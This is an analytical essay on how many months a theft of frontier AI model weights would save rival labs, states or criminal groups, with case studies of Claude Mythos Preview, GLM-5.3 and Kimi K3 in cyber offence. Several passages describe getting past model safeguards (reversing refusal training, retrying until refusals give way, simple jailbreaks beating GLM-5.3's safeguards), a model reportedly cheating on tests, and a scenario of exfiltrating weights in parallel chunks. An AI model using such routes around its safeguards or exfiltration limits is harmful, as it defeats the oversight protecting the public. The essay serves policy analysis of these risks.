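Z.ai took far longer than a week to catch up with Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's short hacking tasks. Four months after Opus 4.6 came out, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was only about level with it. Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* claims that competitors now need only weeks to catch up, citing among its examples the earlier GLM-5, which came out within a week of Opus 4.6 and which many people on social media called a cut-price alternative.

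For a Chinese developer or the Chinese state, the wait ends when the first Chinese model matches the stolen one. Headlines such as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* give the backward-looking lag, but the formula uses the forward-looking one. That lag could be as short as four months, if Moonshot improves as fast as the frontier recently has on the index Raschka uses, or as long as the 11 months that scaling01 forecast for Mythos Preview.

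A criminal group that trains no models usually has to wait a little longer, until someone publishes the weights. Moonshot, for example, planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within 11 days of announcing the model.

| Thief | The wait ends when | L, in months | d, in months (a guess) | Months saved by a theft on release day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival frontier laboratory | Its own next model matches | 1–3.5 | 1 | 0–2.5 |
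| Chinese developer or the Chinese state | The first Chinese model matches | 4–11 | 2 | 2–9 |
| Group that trains no models | Someone publishes matching weights | 4–11, or no limit if publication stops | 3 | 1–8, or no limit |

A thief with a long lag and a short delay would gain the most. The closest match is a wealthy state with good engineers and plenty of chips, but no competitive laboratory and no friendly country to supply it with models.

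### What delays a working copy

Copying the file can be quick. In *AI 2027*, the thieves split a 2.5-terabyte file into 25 pieces, send each from a different server in less than five minutes, and finish in under two hours. A developer can slow this greatly by limiting how fast data leaves the building. At one megabyte per second, the file would take 29 days to copy, which gives the developer time to notice.

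The thief then needs code that spreads the model over many chips and keeps them all busy. Someone who steals this code along with the weights avoids most of the work of writing it, if they have the same kind of chips. Moving a model from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's means rewriting much of the low-level software. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, lists still-maturing chip systems as one of the Chinese laboratories' problems.

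A very large model also needs a lot of memory. scaling01 repeats a rumour that Mythos has 10 trillion parameters. If so, its weights would fill the memory of 125 Nvidia H100 chips, even at one byte per parameter. A commenter on *On Kimi K3* thinks a model of that class probably needs larger groups of closely linked chips, or a newer type of memory, to run well.

Chips are scarce in China. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, Liang Wenfeng told DeepSeek's investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model but could get only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. But 16,000 chips should be more than enough to run copies of a stolen model. Such a shortage delays the thief's own next model much more than the use of a copy, so it lengthens L more than d. Chip controls can therefore increase the months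 a theft saves while reducing how many copies the thief can run in that time.

For this reason, *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, a forum post, argues that export controls should cover the hardware used to run models as well as the hardware used to train them. It predicts that China will steal key American models, after which the balance between the two countries would depend on computing power, how well each side uses its models, and the time needed to adapt the stolen ones. A strong domestic industry shortens that time, and the stolen models may help with the adaptation.

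Adaptation also includes removing the safeguards, which is probably quick. AISI says anyone with the weights can often easily reverse the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, repeating the attempt a few times was enough to get past the refusals. Making a model a reliable part of a secret service's work will take longer, so d, like L, depends on the purpose.

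### The part a thief keeps

Once the thief would have had an equally good model anyway, the time saved is over. But if the copy speeds up the thief's own AI research in the meantime, the extra research remains. With u for the factor by which research speeds up,

lasting gain = (u − 1) × time saved

If u is 1.2 and the theft saves five months, the thief does six months of research in five and ends up one month ahead of where it would have been.

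*AI 2027* measures u in the same way. A multiplier of 1.5 means a company makes as much progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. In the scenario, stealing Agent-1 would raise China's research speed by nearly 50 per cent. Over five months, that would add at most 2.5 months of progress.

However, that multiplier applies only to better algorithms, to which the AI Futures Project attributes about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which a stolen model doesn't supply. If half of progress speeds up by a factor of 1.5 and the rest doesn't, overall progress speeds up by a factor of 1.25, and the lasting gain is 1.25 months.

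u also has to be measured against the model the thief would otherwise have used. If the thief's own best model already multiplies its research speed by 1.2 and the stolen one would multiply it by 1.5, then u is 1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25. The fivefold speed-up that Banerjee imagines would leave a lasting gain of 20 months, but only for a thief whose own models gave no help at all.

Even the lasting part of the gain may fade. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up the leader's ideas. This diffusion closes about 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month. A follower that steals the leader's model has less left to pick up, so its extra progress shrinks by roughly a tenth each month, and half of it is gone after six and a half months. The 10.6 per cent figure comes from assumptions about a hypothetical future rivalry,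 so it shows only that the gain could fade and roughly how quickly.

### Past lags include help from the leader

Followers train on leaders' outputs, hire their researchers and read about their methods, and some may have stolen models undetected. All of this shortens the observed lags. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three American agencies accuse six China-based companies of extracting capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

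The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that the steadiness of China's lag since early 2025 is a sign of distillation, because independent invention would be less regular. This is weak evidence, since a constant shortage of chips would also produce a steady lag.

For most purposes, L should include the lawful and semi-lawful help, because a rival that distils a leader's models today would have kept doing so without the theft.

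If one of these channels has closed, a lag measured while it was open will understate how much time a theft saves. ChinaTalk estimates that China is about six to seven months behind, and that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't closely follow American developers. With d = 1, a theft on release day saves about 5.5 months now and would save about 12.5 months in the second case.

Closing the channels completely would be hard, though. The American think tank CNAS (2026) points out that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, the others can distil from that developer's model. Blocking distillation also wouldn't stop rivals from buying the training material that leading laboratories use. According to ChinaTalk, those laboratories pay a premium for new datasets and training exercises, which the sellers often offer to everyone else far more cheaply some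 months later.

Gan's model shows how uncertain the size of this help is. Suppose a follower is six months behind a leader and keeping pace with it, and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Catching up would take longer than six months because the leader would supply fewer new ideas as the follower got closer. In the simple version of the model, 80 per cent of the follower's progress then comes from diffusion. Without diffusion, the follower would need about 29 months to close the same gap.

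But the answer depends heavily on the assumed lead. If the follower is eight months behind instead of six, it would need 19 months without diffusion, and if it is four months behind, it would need 67. Gan takes the four-to-eight-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgments, not from measurements. A theft saves the "potentially years" that *AI Security Priorities* warns of only if the follower would otherwise have learned almost nothing from the leader, and no real rival is that isolated.

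The only kind of help that L must exclude is past theft of weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented cases as of December 2025, but this is only mildly reassuring because a state would have good reason to keep a theft secret. Undetected thefts make later thefts look less harmful than they are. If a follower caught up in six months by secretly using a stolen model, and would have needed nine without it, the formula would put the saving from a later theft at five months when the true figure is eight.

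Kimi K3's poor results in the assessment by UK AISI and CAISI are some evidence against such a theft by Moonshot. If Moonshot had held a copy of Mythos Preview since the spring, it could have used the copy to train K3 in hacking, with no safety filters in the way. However, a secret service that stole the model might have kept it to itself.

### Equal scores, unequal usefulness

Most measured lags end when a follower reaches the same benchmark score, which may be well before its model is equally useful. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi put Kimi K3 four to six months behind and thought it probably did better on benchmarks than in practice. Moonshot had tested it at maximum effort, and it typically used many more tokens than Fable or GPT-5.6 Sol did on similar tests.

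In October, Artificial Analysis made its index harder to train for. ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* reports that 60 per cent of the new version's weight comes from private questions or hidden answers. The gap between the leader and the best Chinese model grew from 3 points to 12. On one set of very hard questions, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68. Artificial Analysis also gave more weight to long practical tasks, so the private questions explain only part of the change.

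The same update also contains evidence for the other side. In one of its programming tests, a change passes only if the software's maintainers would accept it. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 28 per cent on this test, slightly more than Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Cloutier and colleagues also judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic commercially successful.

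The best answer to the objection is to choose L for the task the thief wants the model to do. If the thief wants it for coding, where open models trail by one or two months, a theft on release day with d = 1 saves a month at most. If the thief wants working browser exploits, L is longer than any general index suggests.

Running costs can make a stolen model less useful. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5, while DeepSeek V4 Pro would have cost $0.28 at its developer's list price. Anthropic's price includes a profit margin that a thief wouldn't pay, but a thief with few chips might still get more done with a cheap open model than with an expensive stolen one of the same ability.

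### A few months in cyber offence

Five months could be most of the time defenders have to prepare against hackers. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes a warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, about AI that could cripple governments and businesses: "The timeline is not years, it is months."

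A theft takes its months out of this preparation time. How much damage that does depends on how long the defenders need. Suppose attackers would get an equivalent model seven months after release, and a theft on release day gives them one after a month. The theft saves six months. With P for the number of months defenders need after the release,

extra exposure = max(0, P − 1) − max(0, P − 7)

If defenders need only one month, the theft exposes them to no extra danger. If they need five, they would have finished in time without the theft, but with it they face four months of attacks. If they need a year, the theft raises their exposure from five months to 11.

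A theft can therefore extend the exposure by at most the time it saves, and by that much only if defenders are slow. Many organisations are slow, because somebody has to install each repair on every machine. AISI's estimate of four to seven months may also be too short for the newest models. AISI says its results can't predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Without a theft, defenders might have had more than seven months, so a theft would take more time from them.

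Some defenders are already using the time before rivals catch up. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers, and that in testing the model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. An attacker with a stolen copy could look for the same flaws. If the theft happened four months before release and the copy took a month to set up, the attacker could start searching three months before the first approved customer.

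## Do past lags apply to models that are withheld or that speed up research?

Past lags were a fair guide in the clearest case so far of a withheld model. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking skills, and by August a Chinese open-weight model could build browser exploits about as often as Mythos could. But rivals could learn from other strong American models in the meantime, so the case doesn't show what happens when only one company has a model that strong. A model that speeds up research could lengthen the lag if its owner keeps it private.

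### Mythos Preview's head start

Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, though scaling01 isn't certain it was the version Anthropic later described. On 7 April, Anthropic offered the model to selected partners through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding flaws in important software. The public got Fable 5 on 9 June. scaling01 thinks Fable 5 is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview, with extra safety training. Their ECI scores are nearly the same: 160 for Fable 5 and an estimated 161 for Mythos Preview.

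Cloutier and colleagues assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, 114 days before it released Fable 5. That gap is about half the seven months OpenAI held GPT-4 before releasing it, but Anthropic never released Mythos Preview itself to the public.

The US government then restricted access further. In June it blocked foreign access to Fable 5, which led Anthropic to suspend the model worldwide, according to the South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026). Mint's *Chinese startup claims it can match Mythos level performance* reports that the restriction also covered Mythos 5, a later model, and that the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6.

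*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's partners used their early access to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A social-media post reproduced in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* summarises a paper that compares 13 of the partners with 267 Chinese technology firms, which had no access. The partners disclosed about 120 per cent more flaws, or roughly 36 extra per firm each month. Compared with 26 large firms from outside China, the gain was about 40 per cent. The smaller figure is probably closer to the truth, because those firms are more like the ones Anthropic picked.

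### Who matched it, and when?

OpenAI's lags behind Mythos were normal for leading laboratories, and it came close to Mythos Preview within weeks. AISI says Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill it has ever observed, both in April. But on ExploitBench, which tests building attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 points and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7, according to the post in Mediafax. By 23 June, OpenAI's specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber was ahead of Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

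Chinese claims to have matched Mythos began in June, but they were overstated. Z.ai said that GLM-5.2 was on a par with Mythos in cybersecurity. Mint reports that the security company Semgrep found GLM-5.2 could match Mythos at finding bugs when given additional prompting. But an attacker also has to turn a bug into a working exploit, and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent on ExploitBench, less than half of Mythos Preview's score. Kimi K3 did little better in July. It also completed the simulated attack on a company network only once in ten attempts, while UK AISI and CAISI report six and seven completions for the most capable closed models.

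Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It had trained the model specifically to find flaws, by letting it practise in controlled environments, and it withheld the weights for two weeks while it tested them (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Anthropic then ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, where the model built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, 2026). The difference is 1.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.3, so this test doesn't show that either model is better. Fasano and colleagues concluded that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

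GLM-5.3 is also easy to misuse. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. For a criminal, that makes it a better substitute for a stolen copy of Mythos Preview than a closed model with working safeguards would be.

Other tests rate GLM-5.3 lower. Barry found a cyber lag of six to seven months. Counting back from the model's launch in August, that puts it at the frontier's level in January or February, before Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to anyone. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multistage attack scenarios, and the model completed three of them at least once. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but that closed models had begun the same progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

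Memory of training data may also have raised GLM-5.3's score on ExploitBench, which is public and uses real flaws in a well-known program. When Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, code that the model remembered from training contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined. But Irregular has seen closed models rely on memory too, so memory could have raised Mythos Preview's score just as much.

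The evidence supports a match at building exploits from known flaws, but not at hacking in general.

For general ability, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best candidate for a model that has caught up with Mythos Preview. Before 1 September, no closed model had scored as high as Kimi K3.1 Pro on the index that Raschka uses, so it must have passed Fable 5, which is about as good as Mythos Preview on the ECI. This evidence is indirect because it combines two indexes.

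| Follower | Date in 2026 | Months after Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview | Months after partners had it | What the follower matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | By 23 June | 3.9 | 2.5 | Beat the later Mythos 5 on key cyber benchmarks |
| GLM-5.3, announced | 14 August | 5.6 | 4.2 | Building browser exploits |
| GLM-5.3, planned release of weights | About 28 August | 6.1 | 4.7 | The same |
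| Kimi K3.1 Pro, weights | 4 November | 8.3 | 6.9 | General ability, judged indirectly through Fable 5 |

AISI warned that its measured lag might not hold for this jump, but GLM-5.3 repeated part of the jump within the old range of four to seven months, about two months after GLM-5.2 came out. For general ability, scaling01 projected a Chinese match after roughly 9 to 11 months, between 23 December 2026 and 7 March 2027. K3.1 Pro's result suggests that this was somewhat pessimistic. But the projection was for the ECI, on which Chinese models usually look further behind, and its earliest date had not yet arrived in early December.

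### What withholding took away from rivals

Withholding a model keeps followers from training on its outputs. Based on IFP's estimate of what distillation saves, losing all American outputs might double the Chinese lag. Withholding Mythos Preview was far from a full cutoff, because OpenAI had a model of similar strength within weeks. If Anthropic is right that Z.ai switched to another American company's model when Fable's safeguards got in the way, the restrictions could delay Z.ai only until a competitor offered a good enough model.

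Withholding hides methods too, but this probably changed little, because Anthropic hadn't published how it built its earlier Claude models either.

Anthropic also announced what Mythos Preview could do, which gave rivals a target, as OpenAI's demonstration of o1 had. The Chinese company 360 Security released a bug-finding tool in June and claimed it was about as good as Mythos. Its chief executive said such a weapon "can’t remain solely in American hands", Mint reports. A developer that keeps even the existence of a model secret gives rivals no such target. Mythos Preview's existence stayed secret for at most six weeks, from 24 February to 7 April, which is too short to show how much difference secrecy makes.

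Withholding models can also make followers look closer than they are, since most comparisons use released models. scaling01 argued in July that this explained much of Kimi K3's apparent success. On this view, OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models because the legal rules for releasing them were uncertain, and nobody would have talked about China catching up if GPT-6 and Fable 5.1 had been public.

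The argument is right about the direction of the error but may exaggerate its size. After GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than both on the version of the Artificial Analysis index then in use. The two American models therefore can't have been as far ahead of Chinese models as scaling01 expected, at least on the tasks in that index. But the American lead reopened when Artificial Analysis made its tests harder.

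A rival's measured lag depends on which date we count from. GLM-5.3 came out 2.2 months after Fable 5, 4.2 months after Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview and 5.6 months after its staff did. The last figure is the one that would have mattered to a thief inside Anthropic's network. If a Chinese developer had stolen Mythos Preview on 24 February to build exploits, and needed two months to get it working, it would have had the capability 3.6 months before GLM-5.3 was announced. If it had waited until Fable 5's release to steal the model, it would have gained less than a week.

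### Restricted versions of public models

OpenAI has since made restricted access a regular part of its business. Its *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two tiers for security work. Daybreak Blue uses GPT-5.6 Sol, and Daybreak Red uses GPT-5.6-Cyber, whose specialised training made it better at finding and judging unknown flaws. Rivals can study the public versions of Sol but have no ordinary way to collect the Cyber model's answers, so a single lag for "GPT-5.6" would be misleading.

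In November, the testing company Vals compared a restricted OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, with an open-weight DeepSeek model on two simulated corporate networks. Mediafax, citing WIRED, says that OpenAI's model reached about 81 per cent of the goals and DeepSeek's 73 per cent. The gap was wider on the harder network, where the attacker had to break into one company to reach another, with OpenAI's model reaching 27 of 31 goals and DeepSeek's 21.

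Vals didn't attack real companies, and the share of goals a model achieves can't be converted into a lag in months. Still, the result suggests that stealing the restricted model would help an attacker little on the simpler kind of network. One attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol, so an attacker could make at least five attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with GPT-6 Sol. Repeated attempts help when a model fails by bad luck, but not when it lacks the skill for a step.

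OpenAI announced a newer restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November. A follower would have had to be exceptionally fast to match it by early December, four weeks later.

### When AI speeds up the leader's research

So far the withheld model has been useful for hacking. A model that does AI research could instead help the leader build its next model faster. Whether that lengthens the lag depends on who else can use the model.

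Suppose a leader and a follower each gain 1.25 ECI points a month, and the follower is 7.5 points, or six months, behind. If the leader then builds a model that doubles its users' research speed and sells access to everyone, both gain 2.5 points a month. The gap stays at 7.5 points, but the follower now needs only three months to cover it.

If the leader keeps the model private, the follower works at the old speed until it has built an equally good one, which takes six months. By then the leader has gained 15 points and the follower 7.5, so the gap has doubled to 15 points. But the follower's own model now doubles its speed as well, and it needs

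15 ÷ 2.5 = 6 months

to reach the leader's new level. The gap in ability has doubled while the lag in months is unchanged. In general, if a developer's speed depends only on how good its own models are, the follower repeats the leader's path six months later, however steep that path becomes.

The lag grows when the same research model helps the follower less than it helps the leader. Automated researchers need chips to run on and more chips to test their ideas. If the follower can afford only enough chips to speed up its research by a factor of 1.5, it gains 1.875 points a month, and the lag is 8 months at the end of the same half-year. After that, the lag grows by a third of a month every month.

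| Who can use the research model | Gap after six months | Time for the follower to reach the leader's level |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, from the first day | 7.5 points | 3 months |
| The leader, until the follower builds its own | 15 points | 6 months |
| The same, but the follower is short of chips | 15 points and growing | 8 months and growing |
| The leader and a thief with enough chips | 7.5 points | 3 months |
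| The leader and a thief short of chips | 11.25 points and growing | 6 months and growing |

The last two rows assume the thief copies the model on the first day and can use it at once. A thief with enough chips ends up 7.5 points ahead of where it would have been, and keeps that gain even after the point when it could have built such a model itself. A stolen hacking model gives no such lasting benefit. A thief short of chips still gains 3.75 points. If the leader sold the same model to everyone as a service, stealing it would add almost nothing to the thief's research speed, so keeping a research model private makes a stolen copy more valuable.

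These numbers are invented, and the doubling is the least certain. If AI had already doubled the pace of research, the frontier should be rising much faster than before. It rose by about 17 points a year on the ECI between June 2024 and November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5, so a doubling would mean about 34. It then rose by only 12 points a year to Fable 5's 160 in June 2026. Measuring to Mythos Preview's estimated 161 in April instead gives 20 a year, but scaling01's range for that score, from 158 to 166, allows anything from 12 to 33. The index therefore shows no sustained doubling up to June.

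AI may still have helped researchers. Each further point may take more work as the easy improvements run out, and a method that researchers find with a private model today may take months to reach a public model.

Followers also have their own models to help with research. One job in AI research is writing kernels, the low-level programs that make a chip run a calculation efficiently. Better kernels let researchers test new designs faster and more cheaply. In July, scaling01 found that Kimi K3 matched Fable 5 at writing kernels on KernelBench, so Moonshot's engineers had about as good an assistant for that job as Fable's paying customers did. But kernels are unusually easy to check, because researchers can test whether a program gives the right result and how fast it runs. Moonshot's models may be further behind at choosing which experiments to run, and a leader with a better private model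 could gain the most there.
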